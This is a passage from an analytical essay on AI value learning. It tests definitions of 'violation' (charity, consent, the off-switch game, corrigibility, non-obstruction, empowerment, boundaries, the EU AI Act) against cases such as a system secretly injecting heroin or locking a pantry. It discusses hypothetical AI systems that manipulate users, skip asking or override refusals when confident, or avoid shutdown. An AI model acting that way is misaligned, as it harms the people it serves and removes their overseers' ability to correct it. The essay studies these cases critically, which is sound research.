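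Their example is a person walking to lunch. Suppose k is 1, a vegetarian café worth 10 is five steps away, and the route passes a shop selling a doughnut worth 6 after three steps. From the start of the walk, the café looks better, by 10/6 to 6/4. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut looks better, by 6 to 10/3. Someone who doesn't foresee the temptation will set out for the café and end up eating a doughnut. An observer who knows about the bias can infer from this behavior that the person values the café at between 9 and 18.

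The researchers then showed the learner three lunches, two at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The learner gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 human judges who saw the same lunches, 54 percent also thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues take this as support for their model, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly divided. People who presumably share most of their everyday assumptions can still disagree about where someone wants to eat.

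Their list of errors doesn't include losing control after an injection. A learner that used this list, and allowed rewards to depend on injections, would therefore tend to infer the exception. Engineers could add the missing error, but the learner would then have two possible explanations, loss of control and a reward containing the exception, and what it inferred would depend on the probabilities the engineers had assigned to each.

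A system might instead learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people who moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some planned perfectly, others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half also acted partly at random. The system used a neural network to represent the planner.

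Because of the impossibility results, the researchers had to make some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They also either gave the system the true rewards for some tasks or started the network off as a nearly perfect planner. To measure success, they had an ideal planner pursue the inferred rewards and compared the true reward it collected with the maximum possible.

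| How the system modelled the person | Share of the maximum reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows that a version can predict moves well and still infer rewards badly. When the person was a perfect planner, this version predicted their moves in new layouts better than the version that started from perfect planning (72 percent versus 64 percent), but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

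The learned planners beat the fixed ones in the table, but a neural network only approximates planning. When an exact model of a perfect planner replaced the network, the system got 98 percent of the reward from people who did plan perfectly, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planner that knew some rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation was much larger than the benefit of learning biases, though their full results are more mixed. The exact model also did well with biased people who acted without noise, but it got only about 9 percent from two of the noisy groups.

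The assumption that people plan in the same way in similar environments brings back the exception in the heroin case. If the injected person plans as they did before, their behaviour must have changed because their rewards did. Engineers can avoid this by declaring that evenings with and without an injection are not similar enough for the assumption to apply. Telling the system the true rewards for some evenings would also help, but only if these included evenings after an injection, when the true rewards are in dispute.

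A system that assumes the wrong model of human error can do worse than if it had learned nothing. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with a range of biases and compared what a system learned under correct and incorrect assumptions. When it treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. The system in *Heroin model* went wrong in the same way when it assumed that people are rational.

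With a correct model, by contrast, the system could learn more from a person with most of the biases than from a perfectly rational one, because the biased person's behaviour varied more with what they wanted. In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their driving revealed almost nothing about which one they had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. Their driving gave an observer about half the information needed to identify the reward function.

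Chan and colleagues also found that in many cases, a system that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. They used simulations because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer, and experimenters who were wrong about people's biases would never find out. Such experiments can therefore measure how much a wrong normative assumption harms inference, but they cannot establish which assumption is right for people.

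### How well behaviour serves a goal

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed weighing the simplicity of a goal against how well a person's behaviour serves it. Let K(R) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the reward function R, and V(R, π) the expected reward, judged by R, of following the person's policy π. The weight of R is then proportional to

2^(−K(R)) / P(V(R, π′) ≥ V(R, π)),

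where π′ is a policy drawn at random, with simple policies more likely than complex ones. The denominator is the chance that a random policy would serve R at least as well as the person does. A goal therefore gets a high weight if it is short and the person pursues it with unusual skill.

This deals well with the degenerate explanations that simplicity alone could not exclude. If the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy does equally well, so the denominator is 1 and the goal gets no credit for skill. The same is true if the person is assumed to hate everything they do, since no policy could do worse. If the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the person does, only a copy of their policy would do as well. The chance of drawing that copy is about 2^(−K(π)), but the reward function takes about K(π) bits to write down, so the two roughly cancel.

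The twisted reward can still survive if the injected person seeks heroin skilfully enough. Suppose the exception takes 20 bits, so its complexity makes it about a million times less probable. If the person only nods when someone offers heroin, and one random policy in eight would do the same, skill raises the exception's probability by only a factor of 8. But if the person lies to doctors, borrows money and crosses the city for the next dose, and only one random policy in 2^40 would manage this, enjoyment with the exception comes out about a million times more probable than enjoyment without it.

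On this measure, the better someone is at getting heroin, the stronger the evidence that they want it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's general model, the system turns the person into a perfect maximiser of a new aim, so the person's resulting behaviour would be excellent evidence for the exception. A thorough manipulation might therefore not count as a violation, even though a clumsy one would. Engineers could also reach different verdicts by choosing different programming languages or ways of drawing random policies.

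### Charity towards the injected person

Philosophers considered this problem before anyone tried to build value-learning machines. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, charity, is that the interpreter should assume Karl mostly believes and wants what he ought to, given the life he has led.

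Lewis later explained why making sense of someone's behaviour is not enough to identify their desires. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he contrasted an ordinary desire for a long life with one that has a bizarre exception for people born on a Monday, who want to live for an even number of weeks. Under the principle of charity, we should attribute the ordinary desire. Like Broome's limit on how finely people may describe their options, this principle relies on a view of what is reasonable to want.

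The exception for injections is harder to dismiss than the one for Mondays. A charitable interpreter asks what they would want in the other person's place. If that place includes the injection, the interpreter would probably want heroin too, so charity supports the exception; otherwise, charity counts heavily against the exception. Which comparison we make depends on whether we already think of the injection as part of the person's life or as an interference with it.

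Charity can also make other people seem too much like the interpreter. A sociable interpreter may conclude that a man who spends his birthday alone is making a mistake. Lewis allows for differences in upbringing and experience, but two interpreters with different values could still disagree about which differences are reasonable.

The forum post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* gives a psychological account of why charity feels natural. We understand other people with the same mental machinery we use to understand ourselves, and because their machinery is similar to ours, we tend to agree about what they want. According to the post, preferences are interpretations that look like plain facts because of this agreement, and a machine without our kind of empathy could know everything about human behaviour and still conclude that people are fully rational.

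A commenter objected that an arbitrary scale does not make the thing it measures subjective. A temperature scale could give higher numbers to hotter objects or to colder ones, but some objects would still be hotter than others. The commenter argued that there are likewise facts about which states of mind feel good. This may well be true, but it doesn't settle the heroin case, because heroin feels good and someone still has to decide whether pleasure or enjoyment matters.

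### What language models know about human judgement

Language models have made this problem easier in practice. They learn from human writing, including novels, court reports and advice columns, in which people judge each other's motives and mistakes, so engineers no longer have to program an understanding of addiction or coercion by hand. A current model can explain why secretly injecting someone with heroin wrongs them, even if they then ask for more.

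*Some Comments* questioned in 2019 whether a system could pick up human concepts in this way. It argued that a sufficiently powerful system trained to predict the world would come to describe it in far finer detail than people do, and would then generalise differently. This is less of a problem for a model trained mainly on text, because predicting what people write requires the concepts they use. It may still matter for systems that learn mostly from other data.

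A system can know how people judge without judging as they do. The same model could describe the twisted reward equally well. Engineers therefore have to add an instruction, perhaps to treat something as a mistake if most informed people would call it one. This is still a normative assumption, but one short instruction could replace thousands of separate rules about injections, hypnosis and advertising. Treating the model's answer as final rules out the exception for heroin, while treating it as evidence only makes the exception less likely.

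Some recent work relies on judgements of this kind. For example, Sharma, McCain and colleagues had to decide what counted as distorting a user's values before they could run their classifiers in 2026. De Font-Reaulx's 2025 proposal could also draw on the information language models contain about how a person's values usually fit together.

This approach will probably fail first where a system has an incentive to get round the model's judgement, as the booking assistant did when Williams, Carroll and colleagues filtered its training data. A judge that detects familiar kinds of manipulation may miss a new one. Over time, systems could also influence what people write, and so change the judgements that later models learn.

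The instruction to follow informed opinion also doesn't specify whose opinion to follow or what to tell people before asking them. This hardly matters for the secret injection, because almost any group would give the same answer. It matters a great deal for Diana, whose digital trainer nudges her to exercise when she is tired, because some people would say her tiredness makes her resist what she really wants, while others would say a tired person is entitled to be left alone. Even if a language model reported both views accurately, the designers would still have to choose between them.

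## Defining violation without inferring a preference

People can condemn the secret injection without first working out what the injected person wants. They might object that nobody agreed to it, that it left the person less able to pursue other aims, that it secretly put a drug into someone's body, or that no decent assistant would do it. Each objection suggests a definition of violation that does not start from an inferred reward function.

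### Refusal and consent

Under a refusal rule, an intervention wrongs someone if they have said no to it. Under a stricter consent rule, it wrongs them unless they have said yes.

Under the refusal rule, the injection is a violation only if the person refused such things beforehand, because the system acts in secret and they never get to say no. Under the consent rule, it is a violation either way. The later request for heroin doesn't change this, since the person is at most agreeing to the next dose. Locking the pantry is a violation under the refusal rule if the woman has told the system to leave it open, and under the consent rule if nobody asked her. Neither judgment depends on whether her reward function includes a bonus for locked evenings.

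However, the consent rule forbids too much. A paramedic who treats an unconscious diabetic has no consent, and neither do friends who plan a surprise birthday cake. We could excuse them because the diabetic and the birthday guest would have agreed, but then we are inferring preferences again. A system that used the twisted reward would also infer that the person would have agreed to the injection. A list of exemptions, such as one for emergency treatment, avoids the inference but covers only the cases that somebody foresaw.

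An explicit answer also needs some interpretation. A yes should not count if the person is under hypnosis or thinks the syringe contains a vitamin. The rule therefore requires an assumption about the planner, namely when people's answers are free and informed. That assumption is much less than a full account of what someone wants, because nobody has to work out how much the person values heroin or a feast. Refusals usually need less interpretation still, because honoring a mistaken no often only deprives the person of a benefit. But when Ulysses refuses to stay tied to the mast, his crew must know that his earlier instructions take priority.

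### When a system defers only because it is unsure

A system might obey a refusal whatever it believes about the person's preferences, or it might obey only because the refusal is evidence of them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the second case. In its model, a robot considers an action worth U to a person, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the person decide.

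A rational person allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Asking lets the robot keep the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones, so asking is never worse than acting at once. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

We can apply this to the heroin case. Injecting someone is worth 1/2 more than leaving them alone under the twisted reward, and 1/2 less under enjoyment. If the system gives the twisted reward a probability q and enjoyment the rest, injecting without asking is worth

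q/2 − (1 − q)/2 = q − 1/2.

Asking first is worth q/2 if the person answers rationally, because the system then injects the person only if they would benefit. When q is 0.99, asking is worth 0.495 and injecting without asking is worth 0.49, so the system asks. When q is 1, the system gains nothing by asking.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot is certain of U, deferring is its best choice only if the person is rational. They defend this result with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. That seems right, but a system certain of the twisted reward would treat a refusing adult the same way.

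Neth (2025) showed in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a little doubt about whether a person will answer correctly can be enough to stop an assistant from deferring to them. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because of a bad connection or self-deception, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent.

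For the injection, asking is worth (q − ε)/2, so the system injects without asking whenever ε is greater than 1 − q. With q at 0.99, a 2 percent chance of a wrong answer is enough for it to skip asking. If the system did ask and the person said no, it would treat the refusal as more behaviour to explain through the planner, and would still assign a probability of about 67 percent to the injection being good for them.

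Neth distinguishes deferring from learning. Rob may be glad to hear Alice's answer, but deferring also means giving up the option of booking after she says no. Some agents can even have reason to avoid information, because they give extra weight to the worst outcomes or are unsure whether they will revise their beliefs correctly.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers wanted Rob to defer because they could not be sure of giving it the right goal, and the right initial beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify. It is also little comfort if Rob usually defers, since a single failure could be irreversible. In one example, a system carries out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

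### Making a refusal count regardless

Designers could instead give refusals a priority that no estimate outweighs. If obeying a shutdown instruction merely added 100 to a system's score, a task worth more than 100 would justify disobedience. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a lexical ordering, in which the system first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. The same ordering would rule out an injection that someone has refused, even if the system were certain of the twisted reward.

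*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the goal that a system learns. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goals. The method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected updates, so accepting an update doesn't lower the score. In simple navigation puzzles and coding tasks, systems with such goals accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when no update came.

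A priority for refusals cannot help someone who doesn't know that there is anything to refuse. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore add conditions on what the person knows and on what happens after a shutdown. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- Vigilance: the person tells it to shut down whenever, given the information they have, letting it continue has a lower expected utility for them than stopping it.
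- Caution: stopping the system leaves the person with an expected utility of at least 0, which stands for a neutral level.

Caution prevents a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Together, the conditions guarantee that the system's behaviour has non-negative expected utility for the person.

The secret injection fails the vigilance condition if utility means enjoyment, because the system's plan is bad for the person and they don't stop it. Under the twisted reward, the plan is good for them, so they can be vigilant without objecting. The locked pantry likewise passes if her utility includes a large enough bonus for locked evenings. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility function, although obedience does not. They defend the definition as a precise target that designers may be able to approach without fully knowing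 anyone's values. For example, designers could train systems to explain the consequences of their plans, have AI advisers debate those plans, or use tools that detect lies.

Even a fully instructable system can manipulate people. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The person is better off overall, so a vigilant person need not stop it.

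### Leaving people able to pursue other goals

We may be able to tell that a system has narrowed someone's options without knowing which option they want. Carey and Everitt credit Alexander Turner with a definition of this kind, called *non-obstruction*. It starts with a set of goals. For each goal g, let V(g, on) be what the person would achieve by that goal with the system switched on, and V(g, off) what they would achieve with it off, given how they would act if g were their goal. The system is non-obstructive if

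V(g, on) ≥ V(g, off) for every g in the set.

Locking the pantry is obstructive if the set of goals includes eating the feast. Adding a goal that gives a bonus for locked evenings would not change that, because the system must leave the person no worse off by *every* goal, and the plain goal of eating the feast is still in the set. This is an advantage over inferring a single preference, where the version with the exception can replace the plain one.

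The verdict on the injection is less well supported. Suppose heroin and the feast are both available, and a person scores 1 for getting whichever is their goal.

| Goal | System off | After injection, rational planner | After injection, forced planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feast | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heroin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the injection controls what people do, someone whose goal is the feast no longer gets it, so the injection is obstructive. But if injected people are rational, the injection obstructs neither goal. As before, even a complete policy doesn't show which planner is right. Non-obstruction removes the exception from the reward function but still needs a map from goals to behaviour, and that map is open to the same dispute.

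Designers could add a goal that the injection frustrates under any planner, such as never taking heroin. But someone has to choose the goals, and including every possible goal would forbid almost everything, even freeing a jammed pantry door, which obstructs the goal of keeping it shut. A system's benefits can also hide a wrong it does, because the comparison is with having no system at all. If a system cooks for the woman all year and locks the pantry once, she may still be better off by every goal in the set.

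Carey and Everitt offer a partial defence by proving that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for all changes in the person's goals and behaviour that preserve vigilance. Designers then do not have to predict how people would pursue each goal, because people who understand what the system is doing can stop it for their own reasons. This defence works for an announced lock on the pantry, but less well for a drug that may prevent people from acting on their reasons.

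Non-obstruction also identifies a wrong that preference satisfaction misses. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's instructions and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It works out what the user wants and shuts down whenever that is best for them, so it serves the user's actual preferences well. But if the user had wanted only to be obeyed, they would have received a utility of −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down.

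### Measuring how much a person can control

Other researchers have designed assistants to increase people's control over their surroundings. *AvE* (2020) showed how to train such assistants without information about people's goals. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the assistant maximises *effective empowerment*, a discounted sum over time of

I(a; s⁺ | s).

This is the mutual information between the person's action a in situation s and a later situation s⁺. It measures, in bits, how much knowing the action helps predict what happens later. It is high if the person acts in varied ways that lead to different results.

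By this measure, locking the pantry can be good for the woman. Suppose she chooses with the same slight randomness as before, eating the bread on 84 of 100 locked evenings, and consider only tonight's supper. With the pantry open, she eats the feast about 96 percent of the time, so her choice is nearly predictable and carries only 0.27 bits of information. Locking the pantry takes away her favourite meal but makes her choice less predictable. The choice then carries 0.63 bits, which more than doubles her effective empowerment for the evening.

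An older definition measures the greatest influence the person could have, regardless of what they usually do. If they have three possible suppers, including no supper, their influence is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and locking the pantry reduces it to 1 bit. But this definition counts everything an injected person could physically do, even if the drug prevents them from choosing it.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define power through goals instead. Let C_g be the probability that someone with goal g would attain it, reduced for any delay. Their power, using the exponent the paper recommends, is

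log₂ Σ_g C_g².

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes the woman can reliably get. If the system opened the pantry only half the time when she wanted the feast, her power would be log₂(1 + 1 + 1/4), or about 1.17 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if the system always opened it.

The measures disagree about both interventions. In the heroin columns, the person behaves exactly as in Armstrong's example, without randomness.

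| Measure, in bits | Pantry open | Pantry locked | No injection | After injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Greatest possible influence | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power over goals, rational planner | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power over goals, forced planner | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The injection counts as a loss only when measured by power over goals, and only if it controls the person's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham state that their system needs a model of how people behave given their goals, but argue that it avoids the harder problem of finding out anyone's actual goals, which change and may be impossible to identify. This defence is fair in the pantry case, but in the heroin case the disagreement is about behaviour given a goal, which their system still has to model.

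*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defends effective empowerment partly on practical grounds, since an assistant can observe only what people actually do. It also links the measure to reward. If β measures how reliably people choose better options, and J is the reward they get on average, then over a long enough horizon

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × J.

High empowerment therefore guarantees a high average reward. The woman in the kitchen is not a counterexample, because the average is taken over people whose wants are spread evenly across all possible situations, and she has a definite favourite. But the theorem assumes this distribution of wants and Boltzmann-rational people, so it needs a planner too.

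People do not always want more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family who choose to have a child and can then travel to far fewer places. An assistant should not discourage them. Ulysses asks his crew to take away nearly all his power. Counting goals equally also ignores how much each one matters. If a system locks the pantry but puts an apple and some crackers next to the bread, the woman has four possible suppers. Heitzig and Potham's measure rises from 1.58 to 2 bits, even though she has lost the feast. Weighting the goals by their importance to her would fix this, but it requires finding out what she prefers.

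The approach has nevertheless produced useful assistants. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* scored about 91 points with a simulated partner, compared with 39 for one that inferred rewards and 69 for one that acted at random. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often.

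Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for the person's reward function, and used people's preferences to test it. But an option can win approval without giving a person more power. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers to help train a chatbot. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave higher scores to those with more potential to disempower the user.

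### Limits on means

A definition can also focus on how a system affects someone. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, protects mental as well as physical integrity. One way to make mental integrity precise is to let a system change a person's mind only through things the person can notice and think about. The secret injection and the hypnosis fail this test, but the locked pantry passes because the woman can see the lock and think clearly about it.

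The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a more formal approach in a 2022 series of forum posts on boundaries. He separates a living system's inside from its environment by a boundary, with a passive part that takes in influences and an active part that produces effects outside. In simplified form, a boundary is intact against outside interference if

I(inside next; environment now | inside now, boundary now) = 0.

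Once we know the state of the inside and the boundary, knowing the environment does not help us predict what happens inside next.

If a person's senses and muscles form the boundary, an injection breaks this condition, because the syringe's contents affect their blood without passing through either. Locking the pantry changes only the woman's environment. It would cross her boundary if that included her home, but then someone would have to decide where the boundary ends. The appetite suppressant in her tea is harder to classify, because she drank it herself. The conspiracy theories that a system shows Bob cross no boundary, even if they change everything he cares about, because they reach him through his eyes like anything else he reads.

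Defenders of boundaries can reply that people agree far more about where a body ends than about what its owner wants. A machine could detect a needle entering an arm without a model of the person's reward function. But a rule against crossing boundaries must include consent to allow surgery, and consent brings its own difficulties. The rule also rarely prohibits neglect. A care robot that never touches an elderly man does not violate his boundary, even if it lets him go hungry in front of a full fridge.

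Article 5 of the EU AI Act combines a limit on means with a test of the result. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and the person takes "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

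The counterfactual here compares what the person decided with what they would have decided without the technique. It does not compare rewards. If a court accepted the secret injection as a manipulative technique, the twisted reward would not help the system's owner on this point, because it also predicts that the person would have chosen the feast without the injection.

The owner could still argue that the heroin did no harm, since the injected person preferred it. That argument is difficult to make because the Act's recitals mention serious effects on health and financial interests, which do not depend on what the person wants. Lawmakers have replaced the inferred preference with their own judgement about harm. Saying that the technique impaired the person's decisions also requires an assumption about the planner, namely how well the person would normally decide.

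Article 5 does not cover the locked pantry. The woman eats bread when she would otherwise have eaten the feast, but she knows what her options are. If the system had deceived her by saying the pantry was empty, Article 5 still would not apply, because missing one feast is hardly significant harm. A legislator can defend this gap, because a ban on every influence on a decision would also ban ordinary advertising, and other laws can deal with lesser wrongs.

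### Standards for a role

The limits on means apply in much the same way to every system, but what a system may do often depends on its job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, and that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. A narrow tool would follow standards for its task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

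They base their proposal on a criticism of what they call the *preferentist* approach, which treats human values as preferences and alignment as satisfying those preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may be unable to rank some of those values against each other. Preferences also change over time and conflict across contexts, and expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

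Applied to violation, the proposal suggests that a system wrongs someone when it treats them in a way the standards for its role forbid. A household assistant that secretly injects its user breaks any standard people would plausibly agree to, whatever the user asks for afterwards. A medical robot may give injections only with consent or in an emergency. It is wrong for a household assistant to lock the pantry on its own initiative, but a diet coach may do so if the client has asked for it. The patient's exception for his doctor works in the same way. People can state such exceptions publicly and in advance, so a system does not have to infer them from behaviour it caused.

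Preferences still influence the standards. If stakeholders disagree, someone has to decide whose objections count and what compromise they could reasonably accept. Agreement among the powerful is not enough. In domestic service, for example, employers long set standards that servants had little chance to reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond to such worries by including all relevant stakeholders and favouring agreement-based methods over adding up preferences. These methods are meant to respect each person individually, but they require judging which terms are fair.

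A system can also meet its standards and still serve someone badly. A household assistant might never lie, lock a door or touch anyone without permission, yet make the woman soup every evening when she would much rather have an omelette. If the standards require it to cook what she likes, it has to learn what she likes, which again means inferring her preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, because they object to treating preferences as basic, not to using them. The assistant could use what it infers about her tastes to choose her supper, while the standards for its role determine whether it may lock the pantry or inject her. A wrongly inferred exception might get her the wrong meal, but it could not make the injection acceptable.
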